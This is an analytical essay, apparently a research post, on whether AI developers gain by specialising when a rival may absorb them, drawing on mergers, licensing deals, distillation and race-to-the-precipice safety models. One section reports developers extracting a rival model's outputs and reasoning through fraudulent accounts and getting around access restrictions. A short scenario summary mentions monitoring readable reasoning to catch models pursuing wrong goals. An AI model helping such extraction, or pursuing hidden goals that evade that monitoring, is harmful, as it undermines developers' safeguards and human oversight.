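The leader would finish at month 20 on its own, so absorbing the follower speeds it up only if k is below 4 + 4t. If the follower had worked on A, the joint system would arrive at month 16 + k, so specialising saves 4t months.

| Usable share of the follower's work on B | Arrival with no interruption | Arrival after a three-month interruption | Interruption that cancels the whole gain |
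|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 15 | 8 months |
| 50% | 14 | 17 | 6 months |
| 25% | 15 | 18 | 5 months |
| None | 16 | 19 | 4 months |

The last row also applies to a follower that has duplicated A. With half of B usable and a three-month interruption, the follower receives half of the months saved, which is 1.5 months if it has specialised and 0.5 if it has duplicated, compared with 4 and 2 in the original example. The follower gets less either way, but specialising now gets it three times as much as duplicating, up from twice as much.

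If the interruption lasts more than four months, the leader should not absorb a follower that has duplicated its work. With a five-month interruption, it would still save a month by absorbing a follower whose work on B was half usable. The interruption matters less if the leader's staff continue working on B while the follower's staff join them. For each month of interruption, the joint team then loses only the follower's 4 units of work, which it can make up in 0.4 months.

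A developer that steals the follower's work doesn't get the follower's staff, so it finishes at month 20 − 6.7t + k. If a quarter of the stolen work is usable, the theft saves time only if the developer can make sense of the files within about seven weeks.

### What can change hands

The follower's people and computers account for four of the months saved, and its results account for the other 4t. Some of these are much easier to transfer than others.

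A developer can read a rival's published methods for free, but still has to make them work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would have to train a new model, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months.

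Chinese developers still publish papers on many of their advances, while the leading American ones rarely do, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. Free methods therefore now pass mainly from followers to leaders, who can read a follower's papers without buying the company.

The same method can also be worth more to the leader. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If B behaves like this, a leader with more computers gains more from it than the follower that invented it.

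Code is easy to copy but hard to use without the people who wrote it. When Google was considering buying DeepMind, Google engineer Jeff Dean sat through a day of presentations and then asked to see the code. DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had reviewed nearly all of it, explained it to him file by file. They recalled this in a 2026 interview, whose transcript The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. DeepMind had about 60 employees then, and no single engineer could explain a frontier developer's code in this way today.

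Training data probably loses the least value in transfer, since the absorbing developer can train its own model on the same files. It may also be the most valuable thing the follower has. Epoch AI thinks that better data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the recent fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

Model weights are files, so the absorbing developer can copy them and, with suitable machines, run the model almost at once. Adding the model's abilities to another model is much harder.

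Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* points out that such researchers bring more than the contents of papers and code. They can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, have experience running enormous experiments, and attract other scientists. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic, and that Dean's departure became public in August.

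An absorber can lose the staff it hires. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of the team at his company, Character.ai, but he still went to a competitor. An absorber that depends on the follower's staff to understand B should have them teach others quickly.

Computers are useful to almost any developer, whatever the previous owner used them for. Second Thoughts reports that Elon Musk's company xAI couldn't use its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it to Anthropic. Anthropic didn't have to absorb xAI's research to get the machines. A leader that can rent or buy computers without absorbing a follower will pay the follower less for the part of the saving that comes from extra capacity.

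### Why two trained models cannot simply be joined

Suppose a developer that has absorbed another owns the weights of both their models and wants a single model that combines ability A from one with ability B from the other. It can't just average the two sets of weights, because the effect of each weight depends on all the others, and two training runs arrange them differently.

The problem appears even in a tiny network that takes two numbers, x and y, and has two internal units. Each unit outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise.

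- Model 1 sends x to the first unit and y to the second, then subtracts the second unit's output from the first's.
- Model 2 sends y to the first unit and x to the second, then subtracts the first unit's output from the second's.

If x is 3 and y is 1, both models return 2, and they agree on every other pair of numbers too. If their weights are averaged, each unit receives half of x plus half of y, which is 2 here. But each unit's output is weighted +1 in one model and −1 in the other, which averages to zero, so the averaged model returns 0 whatever numbers it receives.

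Here one could swap the two units in one model before averaging. In models with billions of weights, finding matching units is far harder, and there may be no match if the models have different designs. Averaging often works for two models that started as copies of the same trained model, because their units still line up, but rival developers usually train their own models from scratch.

The absorber could keep both models and send each question to the more suitable one. That works if A and B are separate skills, such as translating text and recognising images, but not if a single task needs both at every step.

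It could also train a new model on the old models' outputs, a technique called distillation. In the interview about Gemini, Oriol Vinyals describes an early Google project that trained 50 image models on 300 million pictures. One model specialised in cars, another in wild animals, and so on. The team distilled all 50 into a single model, which was much more accurate than any one model trained directly on the pictures.

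The absorber could instead repeat the training that produced B, using its own model. Google had separate lines of models for understanding text and generating video. Kavukcuoglu says in the same interview that Google combined them in Gemini Omni by training for both together, so it had to train again even though it owned both lines.

So B is most useful to the leader when the leader gets both the method and its data. A follower that hopes to sell B should keep good records of how it trained the model, including the experiments that failed, because the records may save the leader more time than the finished weights.

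### How quickly rivals catch up

The progress of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives some idea of how long one developer takes to match another's result without being given it. Most of the best closed models come from a few American companies, and many of the best open models come from Chinese developers with much less computing power.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its general index of ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, instead measured how long an open model took to beat an early closed model of each new kind.

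| What the models had to do | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Match the first reasoning model, Cloutier and colleagues | 8.5 months |
| Match early models for coding and other long tasks, Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8–6 months |

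These figures measure two kinds of lag, which scaling01 distinguishes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. Epoch AI's figures are backward-looking, but a follower deciding whether to sell needs the forward-looking lag, which depends on how fast the follower will improve.

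The real gap may be larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

A lag of four to eight months is shorter than the ten months the leader in the example would need to develop B alone. But the open developers could study and query the closed models they were trying to match, whereas the follower can keep B private. A follower that releases a product based on B gives the leader a chance to catch up without buying it.

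The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls quickly once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the research institute MIRI, tracked the least training compute needed to reach various test scores between 2023 and 2025. This fell 16-fold a year by the median across the scores, or about 60-fold by a weighted average. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

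One commenter objected that the result depended on two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The author removed them and got 16 and 44 times. A more serious weakness is that the estimates for individual scores range from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI puts the overall rate at about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50. Either estimate suggests that a leader could soon retrain a model like the follower's for much less than the follower spent. Neither is much help in estimating how long the leader would need to find an idea that nobody has shown to work.

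### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation also works between companies, with or without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

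According to Anthropic, the three developers concentrated on coding, using software tools, and reasoning over long tasks, where Claude most differed from its competitors. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would give it examples for training its own models to reason. If this is accurate, the three were copying what the leader did best, though each may also have been developing something of its own.

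Anthropic has an interest here, since it uses the episode to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. But other companies have complained too. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, Just Security reports. Google has said that somebody sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East.

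These complaints show how often developers believe copying happens, but not how much it helps. Epoch AI looked at smaller models trained with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as the teacher. On one hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, the largest student model 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. On an easier test, R1 scored 97.3% and the smallest student 83.9%. Easier tests may therefore understate how far a student model falls short of its teacher.

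Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a poorer developer use several times less computing power, but that this isn't enough to close a tenfold gap. That developer would probably still need to do its own large-scale training by trial and error to become good at reasoning in many settings. The original developer can also keep its best model private, leaving no outputs to copy.

### Whether frontier developers specialise or converge

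Frontier developers have sometimes worked on different things for a while, but they tend to converge on the same work once one of them succeeds. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are an example. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* calls it the first really capable open reasoning model. Several other developers released their own within months.

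Not all of this was copying. Cloutier and colleagues note that every major developer was already publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024. The others may have been heading for the same result, so o1 showed them that it was worth spending heavily to get there. Epoch AI compares this to runners who break a four-minute mile once somebody has shown it can be done. Anthropic's complaint concerns the use of Claude, so it doesn't show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's outputs when it built R1.

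There was more specialisation at first in coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks with little supervision. While OpenAI and Google competed for the best reasoning scores, Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at programming. It made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that at the end of that year OpenAI's rival product, Codex, was still crude by comparison, and that OpenAI was also spending time on projects such as web browsers. Second Thoughts reports that by spring 2026 OpenAI had improved Codex rapidly and many users were switching back to it.

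Google was slower to change direction. An engineer at Google DeepMind told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chat. Coding later became a major focus, and Vinyals described it as the main focus of Gemini 3.5 Flash. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive. According to an entrepreneur quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google had to catch up in coding to be competitive, whereas Hassabis thought other directions, such as world models (which simulate how an environment behaves), mattered more in the long run. Google didn't attribute the leadership change to delayed models.

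OpenAI and Google clearly followed Anthropic into coding agents, but there is no public evidence that they copied its methods. If Anthropic's account is right, MiniMax also copied the outputs of Anthropic's models. The main attraction of coding agents was probably money. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since Claude Code's general release. Coding agents are therefore more like an A that already sells than a B that is worthless until the whole system exists.

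Convergence has a mixed effect on the value of specialising. If both developers use similar designs and tools, the leader can use more of the follower's work, so t is higher. But the leader is also more likely to have already found the same results, especially when both companies' researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers.

### Google Brain and DeepMind

A company can own two AI developers without combining their work. Google bought DeepMind years before merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and until the merger the two ran separate projects. Vinyals led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind, while Dean helped direct Google's PaLM models.

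Dean recalls writing in a memo that it was silly to split their computers between the projects. He also thought their best ideas were scattered across teams that didn't really collaborate. His first complaint was about capacity, which gives four months in the example, and his second was about results, which give 4t. Both groups were building large language models, so much of the gain probably came from pooling computers rather than from adding a missing technology.

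*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023 and said it would "significantly accelerate" progress. Work on Gemini, the joint model, began at about the same time. Dean says the merger was organisationally complicated, partly because the large teams in London and California were eight hours apart.

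The delay k is unknown. A year after the merger, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it had helped to speed up Gemini, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. But he had ordered the merger himself, and nobody can say when the separate groups would have produced an equally good model. In the same announcement, he said he was moving more model-building teams into Google DeepMind, so a year had not been long enough to bring all the relevant work together.

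There were signs of strain too. In 2024, PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* described growing fatigue as researchers came under pressure to make products. In August 2026, staff told Nolan that power was moving from London to California, which Google denied. Some of this could have happened without a merger. One engineer blamed burnout on 60-hour weeks spent trying to catch up with competitors, and two separate groups might have worked the same hours.

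The merger also left Google with one set of priorities for its main models. When the merged group was slow to concentrate on coding, Google had no second group with its own large model and plans. Two groups might have made the same mistake, but a company that combines its developers to avoid duplication gives up the chance that one of them will choose better.

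## How likely absorption is, and on what terms

Google could merge its two AI groups whenever it chose because it owned both. Independent developers need a contract to combine, unless a government orders it or one steals from the other. A follower choosing between A and B has to guess which route absorption will take and what it will receive. Deals made since 2024 offer some evidence, though most were between a very large company and a much smaller one.

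### Buying a company or hiring its staff

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had trained its own chatbot. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Google's deal with Character.ai later that year took the same form. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the Inflection deal and decided that hiring a team along with its know-how can count as a merger. It still cleared the deal because it didn't think Inflection was a strong competitor.

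In a deal like this, the licence fee goes to the company and its investors, while the staff get new jobs. If the buyer mainly wants the staff, it is in effect paying per researcher, and that gives the follower no reason to prefer B.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular programming tool, worked differently. In April 2026, two months after merging with Musk's xAI, SpaceX announced what Tunguz, who writes about technology investment, described as a $10 billion collaboration with an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year. The purchase price was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. Cursor had customers but lacked xAI's enormous computing power, while xAI's Grok models had lost much of their popularity.

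An option can strongly reward specialising. In the unequal race, absorbing the follower saves the leader eight months if the follower has worked on B and four if it has worked on A. Suppose each month is worth 1 and the leader holds an option to buy the follower for 5. The leader will use the option if the follower has worked on B, because it gets 8 for 5, but will let it lapse if the follower has worked on A. The two could still negotiate a lower price, and an equal split of the gain of 4 would give the follower 2. So the follower earns 5 from B and at most 2 from A.

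This depends on the price. If the option price were below 4, the leader would buy the follower in either case, and the follower would have no reason to prefer B. If it were above 8, the leader would never use the option.

Agreeing the price early also protects a follower that has to share its work before the sale is complete. SpaceX and Cursor trained a model together. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its release as Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and Shah and Kalia (2026) put the completion of the purchase in August. SpaceX therefore benefited from some of Cursor's work before it owned the company. Without an agreed price, SpaceX could have learned what it needed and then offered less.

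SpaceX paid for Cursor in its own shares. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*, the number of shares depended on their average price over the seven trading days before completion. Cursor's owners would therefore get about $60 billion worth however the share price moved before then. After completion, the value of their shares would rise and fall with SpaceX's share price.

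This gave them only a small stake in SpaceX's success. Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's value at $2.64 trillion in June, so $60 billion would buy about 2% of the combined company. Suppose a tenth of SpaceX's value depended on one AI system, and Cursor's work brought that system forward by four months. At a discount rate of 2% a month, SpaceX would gain about $22 billion. Cursor's former owners would get roughly half a billion of that, less than 1% of what they received for the company. If the prospect of a sale affected Cursor's research, it was probably because of the $60 billion rather than what the shares might earn later.

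Some buyers also pay employees to stay. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the price includes up to $1 billion, about 8%, to retain employees. Such payments help a buyer that needs the staff to explain their work, but they reward employees for staying, not for pursuing any particular line of research.

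### When governments stop a deal

The Nvidia deal still needs regulators' approval and should close in the first half of 2027. Meta announced its purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based start-up with Chinese roots, in December 2025, and Chinese authorities began a security review in January. *China shuts down Manus acquisition* reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission then ruled against the purchase and required everyone involved to withdraw. The authorities had raised concerns about technology exports and data transfers. Moving abroad evidently doesn't free a company with Chinese roots to sell itself to an American one.

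The rules in Europe and America are changing too. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, and that legislators and enforcers are rewriting the rules on which mergers companies must report. A follower that hopes to sell B in two years can't be sure what the law will allow by then.

A small company can still expect to find a buyer more easily than a large one, because the authorities have less reason to object to the sale and more companies can afford it.

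### What a purchase can cut off

A buyer can also lose access to other companies' technology because of a purchase. Cursor let programmers use models from several developers, including OpenAI. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It would not provide Cursor with any future models in the meantime. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them before.

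When the deadline came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX covering Cursor, which had by then been renamed Grok Build. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. It also gives Grok Build access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

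OpenAI hasn't explained the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI may want the revenue before it lists its shares, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computers to OpenAI.

The dispute still matters to a follower whose work depends on another company. Suppose the follower builds B with tools that a third developer will withdraw if the follower sells to the leader, and that replacing them takes three months. The sale then saves the leader five months instead of eight. That is only one month more than it would save by buying a follower that had duplicated A and needed no such tools. Before specialising, the follower should check which of its contracts would survive a sale.

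### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, describes a way to combine two projects without a purchase. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The Charter leaves the details to separate agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years.

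Taken literally, this trigger would require a follower that had made the same promise to help from the first day of the unequal race, because the leader needs only 20 months to finish alone. The follower wouldn't need to be paid to work on B if it cared more about the result than about who achieved it.

The promise survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, at least on paper. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who monitor the restructuring, found in September that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, but that OpenAI had given little public sign of how it now regards the promise. The report asked the company to explain how it would carry out the promise.

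OpenAI issued a statement of principles in April 2026, and its public policy agenda in June named five core principles that guide its work, the first of them "democratization". In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The essay gives a rival little reason to count on OpenAI to stop competing at the last moment, though a company could believe this and still do so.

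OpenAI would also have to decide that the rival was close to AGI and deserved help. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. A company that thinks it is about to finish first is unlikely to conclude that another project has already triggered the promise. OpenAI would also have trouble calling Musk's project value-aligned after what it said about SpaceX in August.

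Antitrust law may be a further obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging". OpenAI made its promise alone, not by agreement with a competitor, but it would need such an agreement to carry the promise out, and somebody would probably challenge that agreement.

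The Charter doesn't say what OpenAI would receive for its help. On safety and security matters, the restructuring requires the company's directors to consider only its mission and to disregard shareholders' financial interests. If assisting a rival counts as a safety or security matter, the directors could do it at the shareholders' expense. OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets the rule, so its staff and investors can't count on the promise to give them a share of a rival's gains.

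### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft gets much of what an absorber would get from OpenAI without owning the company outright. Its rights have changed several times, as *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows from the two companies' announcements.

- In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.
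- An agreement in 2023, which the companies did not publish, reportedly defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.
- In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel did so, or after 2030 at the latest.
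- Since April 2026 Microsoft has had a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but other companies can have one too. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress its technology makes.

Under the earlier terms, a declaration of AGI would have limited Microsoft's licence just when it became most valuable. A leader that relied on a follower for B under such a contract could lose access to B on the day the whole system worked, so it would have good reason to develop its own B, even though this would duplicate research it was already paying for. Microsoft now has less to fear from a declaration of AGI, but it is still investing in its own models. The licence runs until 2032, and Microsoft's own research helps it maintain its absorptive capacity until then.

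With a non-exclusive licence, a follower can license B to the leader, stay in business, and license B to others as well. It might earn less from each buyer, since the leader would no longer be paying to keep B from its competitors, but it could be paid without being taken over.

### Mergers led by a state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to join it more or less "voluntarily", perhaps through a joint venture like the government's arrangements with defence contractors.

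His deadline hasn't passed. But so far the White House's new task force on superintelligence has concentrated on rules for reporting breaches, hacks and rogue models, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. The article also says Altman has described to his staff a "CERN for AI", in which the main laboratories would merge or pass their research through an international consortium. He reportedly prefers an international inspection agency, which would leave the companies separate.

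The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes what such mergers might involve. In China, the government gradually brings the best researchers together under one company, DeepCent, where they share ideas, data and computers. In one of the two endings, the American president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing the leader, OpenBrain. They have to sell OpenBrain most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

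OpenBrain also brings in outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. They help it return to models whose written reasoning people can read, so it can notice when a model is pursuing the wrong goals. The rivals' computers make it easier to spend time on this without losing to China. In this story the absorbed companies contribute mostly computing capacity, and OpenBrain doesn't need them to supply a technology it lacks. A follower that expected such an order would be paid for its machines and would have no financial reason to prefer B.

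A follower might still specialise if its concern was safety. If it believed OpenBrain would one day need better alignment methods, it could work on those before the merger and expect its staff to be wanted afterwards. That only makes sense if OpenBrain is neglecting the subject and will listen to the staff it absorbs.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the case for merging Western projects. Pooling their computers could speed up American progress and lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later. A single project would also have no Western competitors to race against, and the government could help it keep its results secret.

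Each of these advantages might shrink in practice. China could centralise in response, and would have a stronger motive to steal from the one project that mattered. A large project could be bureaucratic and less inventive. Forethought, a research organisation, worries most about concentrated power. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outside experts could expose wrongdoing. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it stresses how uncertain this is.

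It also disputes that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs $200 billion and the market for it is worth $500 billion, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. A government can control AI through contracts without merging developers, and competition law normally works against monopolies.

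Forethought suggests that a government could limit the leader's advantage by making it sell the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. A follower could then buy a slightly outdated A instead of developing its own, and put its researchers on B. Duplicating A would make sense only if the older version wasn't good enough.

OpenAI has proposed another arrangement, in which several AI companies would each give the US government 5% of their shares. Not For Private Gain mentions the proposal because OpenAI hasn't said who would give up the shares. The government would profit to some extent whichever company won, so it might be more willing to let the companies cooperate. But the losing company's shareholders would gain nothing from the winner's success.

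### Whether AI companies merged as predicted

The forum post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* expected only two or three major developers to be left within two years. It suggested that xAI might join Meta, Anthropic might join Google, and OpenAI might join Microsoft and Apple. The post is undated, but a reply treats 2027–2029 as three to five years away, so the post probably dates from 2024.

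None of that had happened by December 2026. xAI merged with SpaceX, which Musk also ran. Apple gave up some of its independence, but to Google, agreeing to base its future models on Gemini after delays to its own AI plans. Microsoft has loosened its ties to OpenAI, and Amazon has released an open-weight model. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

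Companies that are short of computing power can rent it, though the post was right that it is expensive. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month until the end of 2029. Anthropic and Google have similar agreements with SpaceX. After the first three months, either side can end Reflection's contract with 90 days' notice. A company that rents may therefore have to find new computers quickly if its supplier decides it has become too strong a competitor, and that could push some of these companies into a merger.

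Some developers are also finding it harder to raise money on their own. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first wanted in its latest funding round, and had lowered its target to $20 billion. But OpenAI isn't looking to be rescued. The round values it at $1.25 trillion, and it plans to list its shares in 2027.

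The same article shows how hard it would have been to guess which of the two companies would absorb the other. At the start of 2026, Anthropic had three-quarters of the spending among about 120,000 businesses using their tools, but by September the two were roughly level. A company that planned its research in January around being the weaker partner in a merger could have found that assumption wrong by the autumn.

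### How large a stake is enough

Even if one of the two equal developers were certain to lose, it would work on B in return for 45% of the prize. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged by exchanging shares at their latest valuations, OpenAI's owners would hold 49% of the joint company and Anthropic's would hold 51%. Both stakes are above 45%, so both companies would gain from having divided the research.

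Such a merger looks unlikely. Competition authorities would have good reason to examine it, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent would have to approve any merger of its material assets and give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control. The companies also don't seem to be planning for one, since Altman has reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to its competitors.

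A small follower needs a much smaller stake because it had little chance of winning the whole prize. A purchase option, or a sale priced on the months it saves the buyer, is enough to make B the better choice. A non-exclusive licence can also be enough if several developers need B. If payment is per researcher, the follower is paid the same for A and B, and after a forced merger or a theft it may get nothing for either. The Charter's promise could persuade a follower that cares mainly about safety to choose B, but it offers investors nothing definite.

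No large developer has good grounds to put the chance of a merger near 88%, the level at which one of the two equal developers could justify giving up A for good. But a small company that has already signed an agreement to be bought might reasonably stop preparing to finish alone.

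## Effects on arrival dates and on safety

A deal can still fall through after the companies announce it, as Meta's purchase of Manus did. In the unequal race, a failed deal does no harm if both developers have kept working as though they might have to finish alone, but it is a serious setback if one has stopped to wait for the other.

| Case | Leader's system | Follower's system |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer works alone | Month 20 | Month 30 |
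| Leader absorbs follower at month 10, after the follower worked on B | Month 12 | None of its own |
| Leader absorbs follower at month 10, after the follower worked on A | Month 16 | None of its own |
| Leader waits for B and gets it at month 15 | Month 15 | None of its own |
| Leader waits for B and the deal fails | Month 25 | Month 30 |
| The same, but the follower can no longer do A | Month 25 | Never |

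### What a failed deal costs

Once the leader has A, it can work on B or wait for the follower's version, due at month 15. If that version arrives on time and works immediately, the leader loses no time by waiting. If the follower withholds it, waiting delays the leader by five months, as it did for the leader that hoped to copy B.

Waiting lets the leader use 30 units of research for something else. If the deal has a 20% chance of failing, waiting delays the system by one month on average, so the leader should wait only if the other research is worth more than that month. If the chance of failure is 50%, the average delay is two and a half months, and the other research has to be worth more than that.

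Waiting by the leader also makes it more tempting for the follower to withhold B. At month 15, B saves five months for a leader that has been working on it and ten months for one that has not. If the leader and follower split the gain equally, the follower can ask for twice as much from a leader that waited. The leader should therefore agree on what it will give for B before it stops working on B itself.

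A follower that has lost the ability to do A has no arrival date of its own, because it can't use B unless somebody buys the follower or sells it A. If the follower can still do A, the failed deal leaves the leader only five months ahead instead of ten, which may affect how careful the leader can be.

### How a close race reduces precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard model of this problem. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

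A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader's is higher than the next team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

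s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that satisfies this condition. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If a failed deal halved the gap, that chance would fall to 10%.

Knowing more about capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and µ equal to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
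|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67% at an enmity of 1, and from zero to 33% at an enmity of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. However, adding a team lowers the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

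This complicates the advice to tell a rival what one is working on, because announcing that B is nearly finished also shows the rival how close the race is. The model has only one kind of capability, so it can't show whether the time saved is worth the extra danger. However, developers could announce their subjects without revealing their progress.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A follower that expects a fair price for its work may feel less need to catch up, although the experiment did not test this.

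### What a stake does to enmity

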